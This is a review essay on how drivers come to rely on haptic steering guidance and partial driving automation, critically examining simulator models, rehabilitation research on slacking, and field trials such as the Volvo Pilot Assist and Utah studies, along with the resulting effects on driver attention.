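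The last column of the table shows another problem. Based on the published figures for the simulated car, holding the wheel at 0.5 radians takes about 2.06 newton metres in total. The low-reliance driver and the motor together almost provide this, but the high-reliance driver and the motor provide only 1.6. The wheel would start to turn back towards the centre and the car would run wide until the reflex, the driver's own corrections or stronger guidance made up the difference. Part of the high-reliance driver's apparent reduction in effort is therefore a shortfall in the torque needed to hold the wheel.

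The published settings would also produce more than 0.6 newton metres of guidance on this bend. The simulated car would be turning at about 0.125 radians per second, so its heading would differ by about 0.09 radians from the lane's direction 0.7 seconds ahead. The guidance system applies 10 newton metres per radian of that difference, which comes to roughly 0.9 newton metres. The driver then applies 1.1 newton metres at low reliance, 1.05 at middle reliance and 1.0 at high reliance. If the guidance supplies 1.0 newton metre, all three drivers apply the same torque, and beyond that the high-reliance driver applies the most. With the published settings, then, reliance makes little difference to effort on a steady bend.

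Reliance had a clearer effect on lane keeping in the team's simulations, which compared three virtual drivers with processing delays of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. The longest delay represented a driver whose visual attention had declined. Neither the guidance nor the degree of reliance noticeably affected the quickest driver's lane keeping. The slowest driver stayed much closer to the lane centre with guidance, and closest at high reliance, but high reliance also led to the largest errors when the guidance suddenly failed.

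### What the 14 drivers did

Wang and colleagues estimated real drivers' gains using the simulator experiment with 14 men described earlier. The data came from an earlier study of where drivers look. The men were 21 to 54 years old and drove in the 3.6-metre-wide left lane of a two-lane expressway. The researchers discarded the first half of each drive to give the men time to get used to the guidance, then adjusted the model's parameters until its driver torque matched the torque measured in the second half as closely as possible.

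The average fit was 76% for manual driving and 69% for driving with guidance, where 100% is a perfect match. Among individual drivers, the fit with guidance ranged from 52% to 74%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the complicated interaction between driver and guidance. They also note that people naturally cut curves, even when asked to follow the centre, and this probably lowered the fit as well. Simulated cars steered by the fitted models stayed within 22 centimetres of the measured paths on average.

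With guidance, average K_d fell 16%, from 3.76 to 3.15, and was lower in 11 of the 14 men. Men with a lower K_hg also tended to have a lower K_d. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on haptic guidance reduces steering effort.

The main weakness of this conclusion is that K_d and K_hg may not measure what Wang and colleagues take them to measure, and testing a hundred more drivers in the same way would not settle that. The small number of drivers is a lesser problem, because a paired t-test on the published values suggests that a drop in K_d this large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. However, all the participants were men and most were young, so the result may not apply to other drivers.

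The two gains, K_d and K_hg, have a correlation of 0.98 across the 14 drivers. Differences between people are seldom so strongly correlated, and the fitting method may have produced much of the pattern. On a bend, guidance torque and target wheel angle increase roughly together because both depend on the road's path. A higher K_hg can therefore offset the driver torque added by a higher K_d. Many different pairs of gains predict nearly the same torque, so the fitting procedure can barely distinguish them.

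Two drivers from opposite ends of the scale illustrate the problem, because by the model's estimate both saved about 40% of their steering torque. One had a K_d of 2.30 and a K_hg of 0.002, which would mean he relied almost completely on the guidance. The other had a K_d of 3.99 and a K_hg of 0.97, which would mean he hardly relied on it at all. On the bend in the worked example, with 0.9 newton metres of guidance, the model gives driver torques of 1.15 and 1.12 newton metres respectively. Their manual gains correspond to 1.84 and 1.97 newton metres on the same bend.

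The second man's K_d was slightly higher with guidance than without it, although his estimated torque fell by more than the first man's. K_d is therefore an unreliable sign of effort when K_hg also varies. Wang and colleagues do not report how driver torque itself changed, which would have been a more direct test.

When the researchers fitted the model to driver torque alone, the data did not determine its parameters well, so they required it to match the target wheel angle too. This helps determine the visual part of the model, but the target angle does not depend on K_d or K_hg, so it cannot separate them. Another sign of difficulty is that, for 7 of the 14 men, the estimated processing delay with guidance fell on the upper or lower limit the researchers had set.

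### How much of the saving is arithmetic

Much of the reduction in steering effort comes from the balance of forces on the wheel. In the worked example, the low-reliance driver saves the full 0.6 newton metres that the motor supplies, even though the driver doesn't let the guidance affect the car's path.

Steering effort also depends on which line the driver wants to take, which the balance of forces does not determine. Drivers who would rather cut a bend than follow the lane centre save effort only if they give up the line they prefer. The Tokyo experiment provides little evidence on this, because the researchers told the men to follow the lane centre, which was also the line the guidance followed. Drivers with no such instruction might resist the guidance more.

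Drivers can apply less torque to the wheel without relaxing, because tensing opposing muscles in the arms is tiring but produces no net torque. In the forearm-muscle experiment, strong guidance nearly halved driver torque while grip hardly changed, so the men's arms may not have been much more relaxed. The Tokyo model cannot represent differences in tension because it uses the same gain, K_nms, for everyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that K_nms could reflect such tensing and plan to let it vary in future work.

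There is good evidence, most of all the direct measurements in the previous section, that drivers apply less torque when guidance steers the way they want to go. The claim that people who rely more on the guidance save more effort remains largely untested. It also risks being circular, because Wang and colleagues inferred reliance from driver torque and so cannot use it as independent evidence of why driver torque fell. A better test would measure reliance separately, for instance by briefly shifting the guidance to one side and recording how far each driver let the wheel follow. Researchers could then check whether the drivers who yielded most also applied the least torque on ordinary bends.

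### Later models that estimate reliance

More recent models mostly concern the decision to switch automation on or off. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) report in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* that some researchers represent reliance as the percentage of time the automation is on. Jeevanandam and Jain's own model uses a driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload to estimate from moment to moment whether that driver will have the automation on.

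Each of these three states changes according to a simple rule. For trust, the rule is:

$$T(k+1) = a_T T(k) + b_T d(k) + c_T$$

T(k) is trust at second k, not torque, and d(k) is 1 when the road is difficult and 0 when it is easy. The constant a_T describes how slowly trust changes, b_T is the effect of a difficult road, and c_T allows trust to drift over time. Perceived risk and workload follow rules of the same form. The model predicts that the automation will be on if the driver's trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below its own threshold, or workload is above its own threshold. It can represent a driver who distrusts the automation but uses it because their workload is high.

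Jeevanandam and Jain tested the model on 16 people aged 19 to 31, who drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city with construction zones. The participants could switch the automation on and off freely, and at intersections they rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident. In most of the fitted models, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for the switching. Workload mattered for only one person, which Jeevanandam and Jain attribute to the drivers having no second task.

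For 13 of the 16 people, the model predicted whether the automation was on or off with more than 80% accuracy. But for three of the 13, it scored between 90% and 100% by predicting no switching at all, because those drivers rarely or never changed the setting. Jeevanandam and Jain also ran a harder test on seven people whom the model had fitted well, estimating the parameters from the first half of each drive and predicting the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them, and the model predicted all three of one driver's takeovers, but accuracy fell to 36% for another driver.

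Because each model needs only a few minutes of one person's driving, Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a car could use it to adapt to its driver, for example by giving a very trusting person more notice before a takeover. But the model treats all time with the automation on the same and does not include steering torque. It may help predict when someone will hand over the steering, but it cannot estimate how much effort two drivers save when both have haptic guidance on and one still does most of the steering.

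## How reliance develops over minutes, weeks and failures

As drivers come to rely on steering assistance, their arms may adjust to the guidance within minutes, but the habit of picking up a phone may take days or weeks to form. A single swerve can undo some of that reliance, at least for a while.

### Adaptation within minutes

People who get physical help with a movement tend to put less force into it themselves. Most of the evidence comes from rehabilitation robots, which help stroke patients practise moving a weakened arm or leg. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls the effect slacking. He describes it as an automatic, slow decline in effort that continues as long as the movement stays accurate.

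*Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a mathematical model in which people trade accuracy against effort from one attempt to the next. A simplified version is:

$$u_{n+1} = f\,u_n + g\,e_n$$

Here u_n is the force a person applies on attempt n, and e_n is how far the movement fell short. The constant g sets how strongly the person corrects the error, and f, which is slightly less than 1, makes the force fade a little each time. If a robot removes all the error, the force only fades. If f were 0.9, for example, the force would drop to 35% of its starting level after ten attempts. Usually, though, the error grows again as the person eases off, and the force settles at the level where correction and fading balance.

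If drivers adapt in the same way, each bend counts as an attempt. Guidance that keeps the car on its line leaves little error to correct, so driver torque should fall over the first few bends without drivers deciding to trust the system. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* instead attributes slacking to a loss of motivation when too much help makes the task unchallenging. Boredom could also make drivers ease off, and some of Huijsing's participants found assisted steering slightly boring.

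A machine that does whatever a person leaves undone encourages slacking. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* summarises work with a robot that used each stroke patient's errors to learn how much force to add. The patients let it do most of the lifting. When the researchers programmed the robot to withdraw force whenever errors were small, the patients worked harder and their errors grew only slightly. A steering system could use the same rule to keep drivers applying torque, although it would then save them less effort.

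Healthy people may slack much less than stroke patients. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) had people follow a moving target with one arm in a robotic support, in two-minute runs. Thirteen stroke patients using their weak arm carried about half its weight themselves. When they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen, they carried only about a quarter. Beeps that came faster as the error grew brought their effort back close to its earlier level. Thirteen people without a stroke needed almost no help to begin with, and the symbols did not make them rely on the robot significantly more.

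Effort is probably more burdensome with a damaged arm, so there is more to gain from reducing it. A healthy driver applying 1 or 2 newton metres to a steering wheel has less reason to slack. The Tokyo experiment with mental arithmetic fits this, since distraction had no significant effect on driver torque there either.

*Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* describes an experiment in which neither stroke patients nor healthy people came to rely on a robot that helped them lift their feet while walking. The patients could see on a screen how well they were doing at each step, which may have kept their effort up. The healthy walkers had only 50 steps of uninterrupted help at the end, which may have been too few for reliance to develop.

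Rehabilitation research therefore gives good reason to expect drivers to adapt somewhat to guidance torque, but not to assume how much or how quickly. Experimenters such as Wang and colleagues allow for this adaptation by discarding the early part of each drive, which also removes the data that would show how quickly driver torque falls.

### The Volvo Pilot Assist trials

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the most detailed trials of how drivers change over several weeks. Volunteers around Boston each borrowed one of two 2017 Volvo S90 saloons for four weeks and drove it as if it were their own. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a hands-on system that adds lane centering and uses a torque sensor to trigger attention reminders.

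Analysts noted from video when drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something that occupied their hands and eyes, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming. This visual-manual activity is an indirect sign of reliance, because a driver who is eating with one hand is probably leaving more of the steering to the car but may still be holding the wheel with the other.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that ten drivers became more likely to handle a phone or let go of the wheel the longer they used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, these behaviours were about as common as in manual driving, or less common.

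IIHS announced the trial's findings in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), then discovered that analysts had miscoded some of the video. In its corrected notice, IIHS reported that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. That figure probably comes from comparing Pilot Assist with manual driving. In a later analysis of the same ten people, the odds of hands-off driving in weeks 3–4 were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, but 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in weeks 1–2.

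In the later analysis, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) added two groups to the original ten drivers. The original drivers, group A, took part from November 2016 to June 2017. Group B's ten drivers took part between June 2017 and March 2018, and group C's nine between July 2018 and May 2019. The analysis covers only driving above 25 miles per hour on motorways and similar roads. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent on visual-manual activity.

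| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Adaptive cruise control, weeks 1–2 | Adaptive cruise control, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7 | 18.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| B | 7.4 | 24.7 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| C | 31.8 | 33.7 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 17.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, so their large increases in distraction started from a low level. From the start, Group C was distracted for almost a third of its time with Pilot Assist, and this hardly changed.

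Reagan and colleagues also estimated odds ratios using a statistical model that accounts for repeated observations of the same driver. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the odds of visual-manual activity were twice as high. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 |
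|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) |
| B | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) |
| C | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

The intervals are very wide. Group A's threefold increase is just short of statistical significance, and group B's true increase could be anywhere from 20% to almost sixteenfold. In weeks 3–4, only group B was significantly more distracted overall with Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

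With Pilot Assist, the share of time group A spent handling a phone rose from 1.3% to 6.3%, and the share spent driving with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group B almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less as time went on, but the time they spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. Group C mostly used phones and the car's controls, and had both hands off the wheel for no more than 2% of the time. Reagan and colleagues note that a trial of Tesla's Autopilot found far more hands-free driving.

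Adaptive cruise control had smaller and less consistent effects. Compared with manual driving, the odds of visual-manual activity with it in weeks 3–4 were 40% lower in group A, twice as high in group B and about the same in group C. The odds did not rise significantly in any group between the two halves of the trial. This suggests that automating steering changes drivers' habits more than automating speed control. However, the drivers chose which feature to use and when, which weakens this comparison. IIHS reports that only four of the first ten drivers still used adaptive cruise control by itself once they knew both systems.

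### Other explanations for the Pilot Assist results

The most basic weakness is how little the first two groups used Pilot Assist. Group A's ten drivers used it for a combined 1.6 hours in weeks 1–2 and 1.0 hour in weeks 3–4. Group B's use fell from 2.4 hours to 0.6. Group B's figure of 24.7% therefore represents about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. One or two drivers eating on the way to work could account for most of that time.

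Volvo also updated its software during the research, though the researchers had not asked it to. After an update in June 2017, lane centering stayed on in places where it used to cut out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. Volvo said its updates also let drivers steer more themselves before lane centering became inactive. Another update, in July 2018, made the attention reminders more urgent, with a red symbol and repeated sounds. Group A drove with the original software, group B after the first update and group C after both.

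The researchers also changed the training and the driving requirement for group C. In training, groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Group C had to drive at least 100 miles a week on motorways instead of commuting five days a week. Its drivers drove more than twice as many hours as either other group and used Pilot Assist for 25.9 of those hours. The better software, more encouraging training and extra motorway driving could each have made them more relaxed, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

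Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) favour the last of these explanations in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They had not expected group C's early distraction, and suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have encouraged it.

Drivers also used the automation less as the weeks passed. After allowing for differences between the groups, Reagan and colleagues estimate that the odds of using either adaptive cruise control or Pilot Assist were 10% lower in weeks 3–4. Use of Pilot Assist fell more steeply in the raw data, from 28% to 16% of driving time across the three groups. If reliance means having the system on, it declined in the same weeks that distraction with the system on increased in two of the groups.

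A change in who was using Pilot Assist could explain part of this. Suppose cautious drivers are distracted 4% of the time and relaxed drivers 20%, and each group accounts for half the time with Pilot Assist on, so the average is 12%. If the cautious drivers stop using it, the average rises to 20% even though no driver has become more distracted. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who tried the system cautiously and then gave it up probably made the contrast larger.

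### Six to eight weeks in Utah

Researchers at the University of Utah tested some of these explanations more directly. Thirty commuters with no experience of partial automation borrowed a Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo or Nissan from model years 2017 to 2019 and drove it to work for six to eight weeks. They also took a supervised test drive before and after those weeks.

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes test drives in which a device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds and the driver pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Drivers who are concentrating hard on the road have less attention left for the device, so the researchers treated slower responses as a sign of more attention to driving.

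On a straight, busy motorway, the average response time with automation fell from 476 milliseconds in the first test to 439 in the second. In manual driving it fell from 431 to 419, probably because people got better at the button task. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 45 milliseconds to 20. On a winding mountain motorway, the gap barely changed, from 48 milliseconds to 45.

By this measure, drivers using automation paid less attention after six to eight weeks than at first, but only on the easy road. Even there, they still responded more slowly than in manual driving, which indicates that they were paying more attention with automation than without it.

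Response time is an imperfect measure of attention, because slow responses may reflect the effort of supervising an unfamiliar machine, including looking at its display, as much as attention to traffic. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no significant effect of automation or practice. A researcher also sat in the car throughout the tests, which probably discouraged drivers from using their phones.

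*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) analysed video of the commutes from the weeks in between. Its main improvement on earlier trials was a weekly control day, chosen at random by the researchers, when participants had to drive without automation. On other days they could use it as they liked. The control day matters because drivers switch automation off in difficult conditions, when they are also likely to put their phones down.

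Drivers texted more with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the control days. The only clear difference from the control days was that they listened to the radio more. Phone use grew over the weeks whether or not the automation was on. Cooper and colleagues conclude that people were becoming comfortable with multitasking in the borrowed car, not necessarily with its automation.

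That could also be true of part of the change in Boston, where groups A and C became significantly more distracted in manual driving too. However, a control day cannot rule out that drivers learned to use their phones with the automation on and then carried the habit into manual driving.

Attention reminders in Utah give stronger evidence of growing reliance, because most of these cars issued them when the driver stopped putting enough torque on the wheel. Among drivers who received any, reminders became more frequent over the weeks. The rate ranged from about one every half hour to almost two a minute. Some drivers treated the reminders as a nuisance and silenced them with a light push on the wheel.

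The amount of use did not change significantly. On average, drivers had the automation on for more than 70% of their motorway time, although individuals ranged from 25% to 99%. These figures are weak evidence of how much ordinary owners use the automation, because the researchers had encouraged participants to use it whenever they felt comfortable.

Cooper and colleagues compare their results with a theory that drivers first learn what the system can do and later become more willing to divert their attention. The theory grew out of two sets of data from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), a research charity that also funded the Utah project, one set came from observing people in their own cars for a year and the other from observing people in loaned cars for a month. The owners had more experience, but they had also chosen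 and paid for their cars. The increase in reminders in Utah fits the theory, but the growth of phone use on control days supports it less clearly.

### Repeated drives with eye monitoring

The cars studied in Boston and Utah are now seven to nine years old, and only the Cadillac among them based its attention reminders on the driver's gaze. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used a simulator at the Technical University of Munich to test a system more like current ones. It was hands-free, drove through town and issued a reminder if the driver looked away for more than 5 seconds at once or a total of 10 seconds in any 30.

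Forty-five people, 38 of them men, each completed five 25-minute drives with a day or two between them. The system handled everything for 22 of them until it failed near the end of the last drive. The other 23 also faced five situations per drive that the system could not handle, such as certain left turns or heavy rain, and had 4 seconds' warning to take over.

Trust before each drive rose over the first few sessions and then levelled off. It tended to grow a little during a drive and fall a little before the next. Drivers who encountered the system's limits trusted it less, averaging 3.21 on a five-point scale compared with 3.54 for the others. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering the limits restrained trust. But the two groups already differed before their first drive, so part of the gap may not be due to the system's behaviour.

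Drivers in both groups looked away from the road around 20% of the time throughout the study. Among drivers with the more capable system, individual glances away appeared to get longer up to the fourth drive and shorter again in the fifth, but the researchers did not test this statistically. They suspect that the reminders prevented a larger change. If so, reliance may have grown without drivers looking away more. The study had no group without reminders, so it could not test whether they had this effect.

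### Reliance after a failure

In their Level 3 simulator study, Ebinger and colleagues also tested what happens when automation fails and then works again. On the earlier drive in heavy rain, participants had also watched the road more, and the share of their viewing time spent on the video fell from 42% to 27%.

On a third drive, the car swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the participants experienced this near the beginning and the others towards the end. All rated their trust aloud eight times during the drive, including 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each swerve.

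Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. The difference was not statistically significant, so a longer run of good performance did not protect trust. Ebinger and colleagues had expected it to, because they thought experienced users would understand the failure better.

In the early-failure group, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until it had fully recovered. Drivers watched the road more after the first swerve, then returned to about their earlier level. The paper's conclusion describes a decrease in monitoring after the failure, but its results show an increase.

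Ebinger and colleagues see the recovery period partly as a drawback, since drivers lose the benefits of the automation while they hesitate to use it. They suggest that cars could help drivers rebuild trust. However, a full recovery within a 15-minute drive may not be desirable. The car had spent about 40 seconds in the wrong lane, and nobody had explained or repaired the fault, so a driver would have good reason to stay more watchful for the rest of the journey.

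Reliance may not recover in the same way on the road. A swerve in a simulator cannot injure anyone, and these participants were allowed to watch videos, which drivers using partial automation are not. The experiment also cannot show whether a failure affects the next journey, because the researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the system.

### Gradual growth or early reliance

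Drivers in group C of the Pilot Assist research appeared to rely on the automation at once, but they could have gone through the same cautious period in their first half hour of use. They averaged two hours each with the system in the first two weeks, while drivers in groups A and B averaged only about 16 and 18 minutes over the full four weeks. Group C's two-week average would hide a cautious period that short. Sorting the video by hours of use instead of by date would help to settle the question.

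A short cautious period, longer for some drivers than for others, fits the evidence better than steady growth in reliance over weeks. In the Utah study, drivers texted unusually little in the first week and at a roughly stable rate afterwards, and how much they used the automation never changed much. In the Munich study, trust levelled off within a few drives. Drivers differed widely from the start, as the range of automation use in Utah shows, and the type of road also mattered.

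The rise in attention reminders is the main evidence that reliance grows over weeks. But the number of drivers studied fell from 30 in the second and third weeks to 12 in the eighth. The project ended that week, so it doesn't show what happens over the years that people usually keep a car.

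## Attentiveness: whether assistance frees attention or lets it drift

Drivers who let the car do more of the steering have attention to spare. They could use it to watch traffic further ahead, or let it drift to a phone or a daydream. Researchers have found evidence of both, partly because they use "attention" to mean different things.

Attentiveness is how far a driver watches the road, understands the situation and is ready to act.

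### Eyes, understanding and readiness

Gaze direction is the easiest part of attentiveness to measure. Researchers use cameras or eye-tracking glasses to record fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and glances, which are whole looks towards an area such as a mirror. They still have to decide what counts as looking away. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, used two definitions for drivers of Level 2 cars. The stricter one counted any look away from the road ahead, even a mirror check before a lane change. The other made an exception for glances that served the driving.

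Researchers usually call the driver's understanding "situation awareness". *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British report on automated vehicles, divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver might see a lorry's indicator flashing, understand that the lorry is about to pull out, and predict that the gap ahead will close within a few seconds.

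Readiness is how quickly and how well the driver could act. It depends partly on the driver's physical position, such as whether the hands are free and near the wheel, and partly on whether the driver expects to have to act.

Any one of these can fail while the other two are fine. A driver on a familiar motorway may know that the lane is clear and have both hands on the wheel, but look down at the screen just as the car in front brakes. According to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash.

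A driver may look straight at brake lights and not take them in because she is thinking about a phone call. Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*, call such lapses "looked-but-failed-to-see" errors, which become more common in visual search when people divide their attention. A driver can also see a van drifting towards him and know that it will hit his car, but not be ready to steer because he has a coffee in one hand and a sandwich in the other. Both drivers would count as attentive by eye tracking, because both are looking at the hazard.

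### The Michigan experiments on spare attention

Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, make the most direct case that guidance frees attention. They tested nine men and two women, aged 20 to 63, at the University of Michigan. Each sat in front of a monitor with one hand on a motorised wheel and drove at a fixed 15 miles per hour. Drivers had to follow a line down the middle of the road and steer around cylinders on it.

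The guidance worked like Steele and Gillespie's earlier Michigan design, applying 1.2 newton metres of torque per radian of error, up to 0.82 newton metres. The system could not detect the cylinders, and the participants knew that avoiding them was entirely their job.

Everyone completed six five-minute drives, with and without guidance in each of three experiments. The first was ordinary driving. In the second, the screen stayed blank until the participant pressed a key with the left hand, which showed the road for one second. Griffiths and Gillespie told people to press whenever they felt they needed to see. Visual demand is then the share of the drive during which the road was visible:

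$$V = \frac{n \times 1\ \text{second}}{T}$$

Here n is the number of key presses and T is the length of the drive, about 300 seconds. Average visual demand fell 29%, from 0.570 without guidance to 0.404 with it, which corresponds to a drop from roughly 171 presses to 121. If drivers pressed at even intervals, each blank period lasted about 0.75 seconds without guidance and 1.5 seconds with it.

In the third experiment, the screen stayed on and one of three loudspeakers sounded a tone every few seconds. Participants pressed a key to show which speaker it was. They answered in 545 milliseconds on average with guidance and 564 without, an improvement of 18 milliseconds before rounding. About 95% of their answers were right in both cases.

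The table gives the driving results. Griffiths and Gillespie measured distance from the line only on the stretches between cylinders.

| Experiment | Guidance | Distance from the line, root mean square (metres) | Cylinders hit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Off | 0.680 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary driving | On | 0.473 | 3.0 |
| Blank screen | Off | 1.412 | 1.8 |
| Blank screen | On | 0.828 | 6.4 |
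| Tones | Off | 0.817 | 3.6 |
| Tones | On | 0.503 | 4.5 |

Guidance improved path following by 30%, 41% and 38% respectively. People looked at the road less but still followed the line better, which is strong evidence that following the line had become less demanding. The tones made path following 18% worse without guidance but only 6% worse with it, and the 6% drop was small enough to be due to chance.

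The faster answers to the tones are weaker evidence. The improvement was 18 milliseconds, only about 3%, and the statistical test treated more than 2,000 answers from 11 people as independent, so the result is less certain than its very low p-value suggests. The improvement also came only from the open stretches between cylinders, where people answered 21 milliseconds faster with guidance. Near the cylinders they answered 10 milliseconds slower, though this difference was not significant. Guidance seems to have freed attention only where it was helping with the steering, and not near the cylinders, which it left to the driver.

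Guidance also made people hit more cylinders. Griffiths and Gillespie had expected people to avoid them just as well with guidance, and they attribute much of the problem to the layout, because the motor always pulled the car towards the line where the cylinders stood. This is plausible, since hits also rose in ordinary driving, when everyone could see the road throughout. The increase in the tone experiment could easily have been due to chance. In the blank-screen experiment, only one of their two statistical tests found a significant increase. A person hit about two of the 30 cylinders per drive with guidance, compared with one every two drives without it.

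### Distracted truck drivers on a test track

Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving*, tested lane-keeping assistance using a task that took drivers' eyes off the road. Fifteen Volvo employees drove a real truck around a 6.3-kilometre oval track in Sweden while adaptive cruise control held the speed at 85 kilometres per hour. The truck was 2.5 metres wide and the lane 3.6 metres, which left 55 centimetres on each side when the truck was centred.

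On some laps, the drivers also did a task at their own pace on a tablet mounted to their right. They had to find the largest circle among many similar ones and tap the column that contained it.

Roozendaal and colleagues compared manual steering with three kinds of assistance. The simplest gave a steady push of 1.5 newton metres whenever it predicted that the truck would be more than 40 centimetres from the lane centre. The second started at the same point but continued until the truck was within 15 centimetres of the centre. The third was haptic guidance.

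All three forms of assistance helped distracted drivers stay in their lane. When drivers did the tablet task without assistance, the truck left the lane an average of 1.02 times per section of the lap. With assistance, the average was between 0.33 and 0.38. When drivers had no tablet task, assistance made no significant difference to lane departures.

The tablet scores barely changed with assistance. Drivers gave about 93 correct answers without it and between 90 and 95 with it, and they did not answer significantly faster. If the assistance freed attention, drivers apparently did not use it on the tablet. They may have used it to watch the road, but Roozendaal and colleagues did not record where drivers looked. One driver said the simplest system gave a "remind me to keep the eyes on the road feeling", so its pushes may have worked partly as warnings.

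The experiment is therefore good evidence that assistance limits the harm distraction does to lane keeping, but not that it makes drivers more attentive. The drives were also short, and the drivers knew the technology and had agreed to be distracted. Roozendaal and colleagues warn that longer use could lead to over-reliance.

### Where drivers look when the system steers

Land and Lee found that, in manual driving, the steering wheel follows the driver's gaze with a delay of about 0.8 seconds (cited in Mars and Navarro, 2012, *Where We Look When We Drive*).

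Strong guidance appears to weaken the link between drivers' eye movements and steering. *Relationship Between Gaze Behavior and Steering Performance for Driver–Automation Shared Control* (2019) describes a simulator experiment in which 15 people drove with no guidance, normal guidance, strong guidance and two forms of automated steering, one with their hands held just above the wheel and the other with their hands free. The more authority the system had, the weaker the correlation between eye and steering movements tended to be. Eye movements also preceded steering movements by less time under strong guidance than under normal guidance or none.

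Drivers may be planning less far ahead if their eye movements lead the wheel's movements by less time. The weaker correlation between eye and wheel movements shows that the driver's eyes contribute less to the steering, but it does not show that the driver is inattentive. When a motor does some of the steering, the correlation would weaken even if the driver watched the road exactly as before.

Mars and Navarro tracked where 17 people looked as they drove round bends in a simulator, sometimes steering themselves and sometimes resting their hands on a wheel that an automatic system turned. In both cases, people looked mostly near the tangent point, where the inside edge of a bend appears to the driver to reverse direction. They spent 72.2% of the time looking within five degrees of it when they steered and 67.5% when the system did. They also looked towards the far end of the bend more often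 when the system steered.

Other simulator experiments found a similar shift. *Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends* (Schnebelen, Lappi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes guiding fixations, on the road one to two seconds ahead, from look-ahead fixations on points further away. Drivers made fewer guiding fixations and more look-ahead ones when automation steered. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that gaze patterns on an oval track were broadly similar in manual and automated driving, but drivers looked about 0.2 seconds further ahead when the car steered.

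This would be expected if assistance freed attention. A driver who no longer needs to watch the next few metres of edge line can look for oncoming traffic or another sharp bend. However, Mars and Navarro gave participants a reason to keep watching by warning them all to expect obstacles, which appeared on four of the eight laps.

*Unveiling Driver Workload Dynamics and Road Safety Risks* reports less favourable results. When the car drove itself, drivers looked less in curves for both guidance and anticipation, and their behaviour only partly recovered when they returned to manual driving. Where drivers look during automation may also affect their later steering. In *Where You Look During Automation Influences Where You Steer After Take-Over*, Mole, Giles and colleagues (2019) controlled where people looked during automated driving and found that this biased their steering afterwards, in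 the opposite direction to that suggested by earlier research.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, compared how much drivers looked at the road and at the inside of the car. Thirty-four people wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated Level 3 car. They had no other task, and a tablet beside them displayed the road type, the speed limit and how well the car could detect its surroundings.

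Cai and colleagues found that the share of time people spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between manual and ordinary automated driving. This comparison therefore does not support their conclusion that manual driving directs attention more towards the road. When the car drove itself, people looked at the tablet about 1.6 times as much as in manual driving, and at the speedometer only about a third as much. During transitions of control between driver and car, attention to the road fell, and people looked at the tablet more than five times as much as in automated driving.

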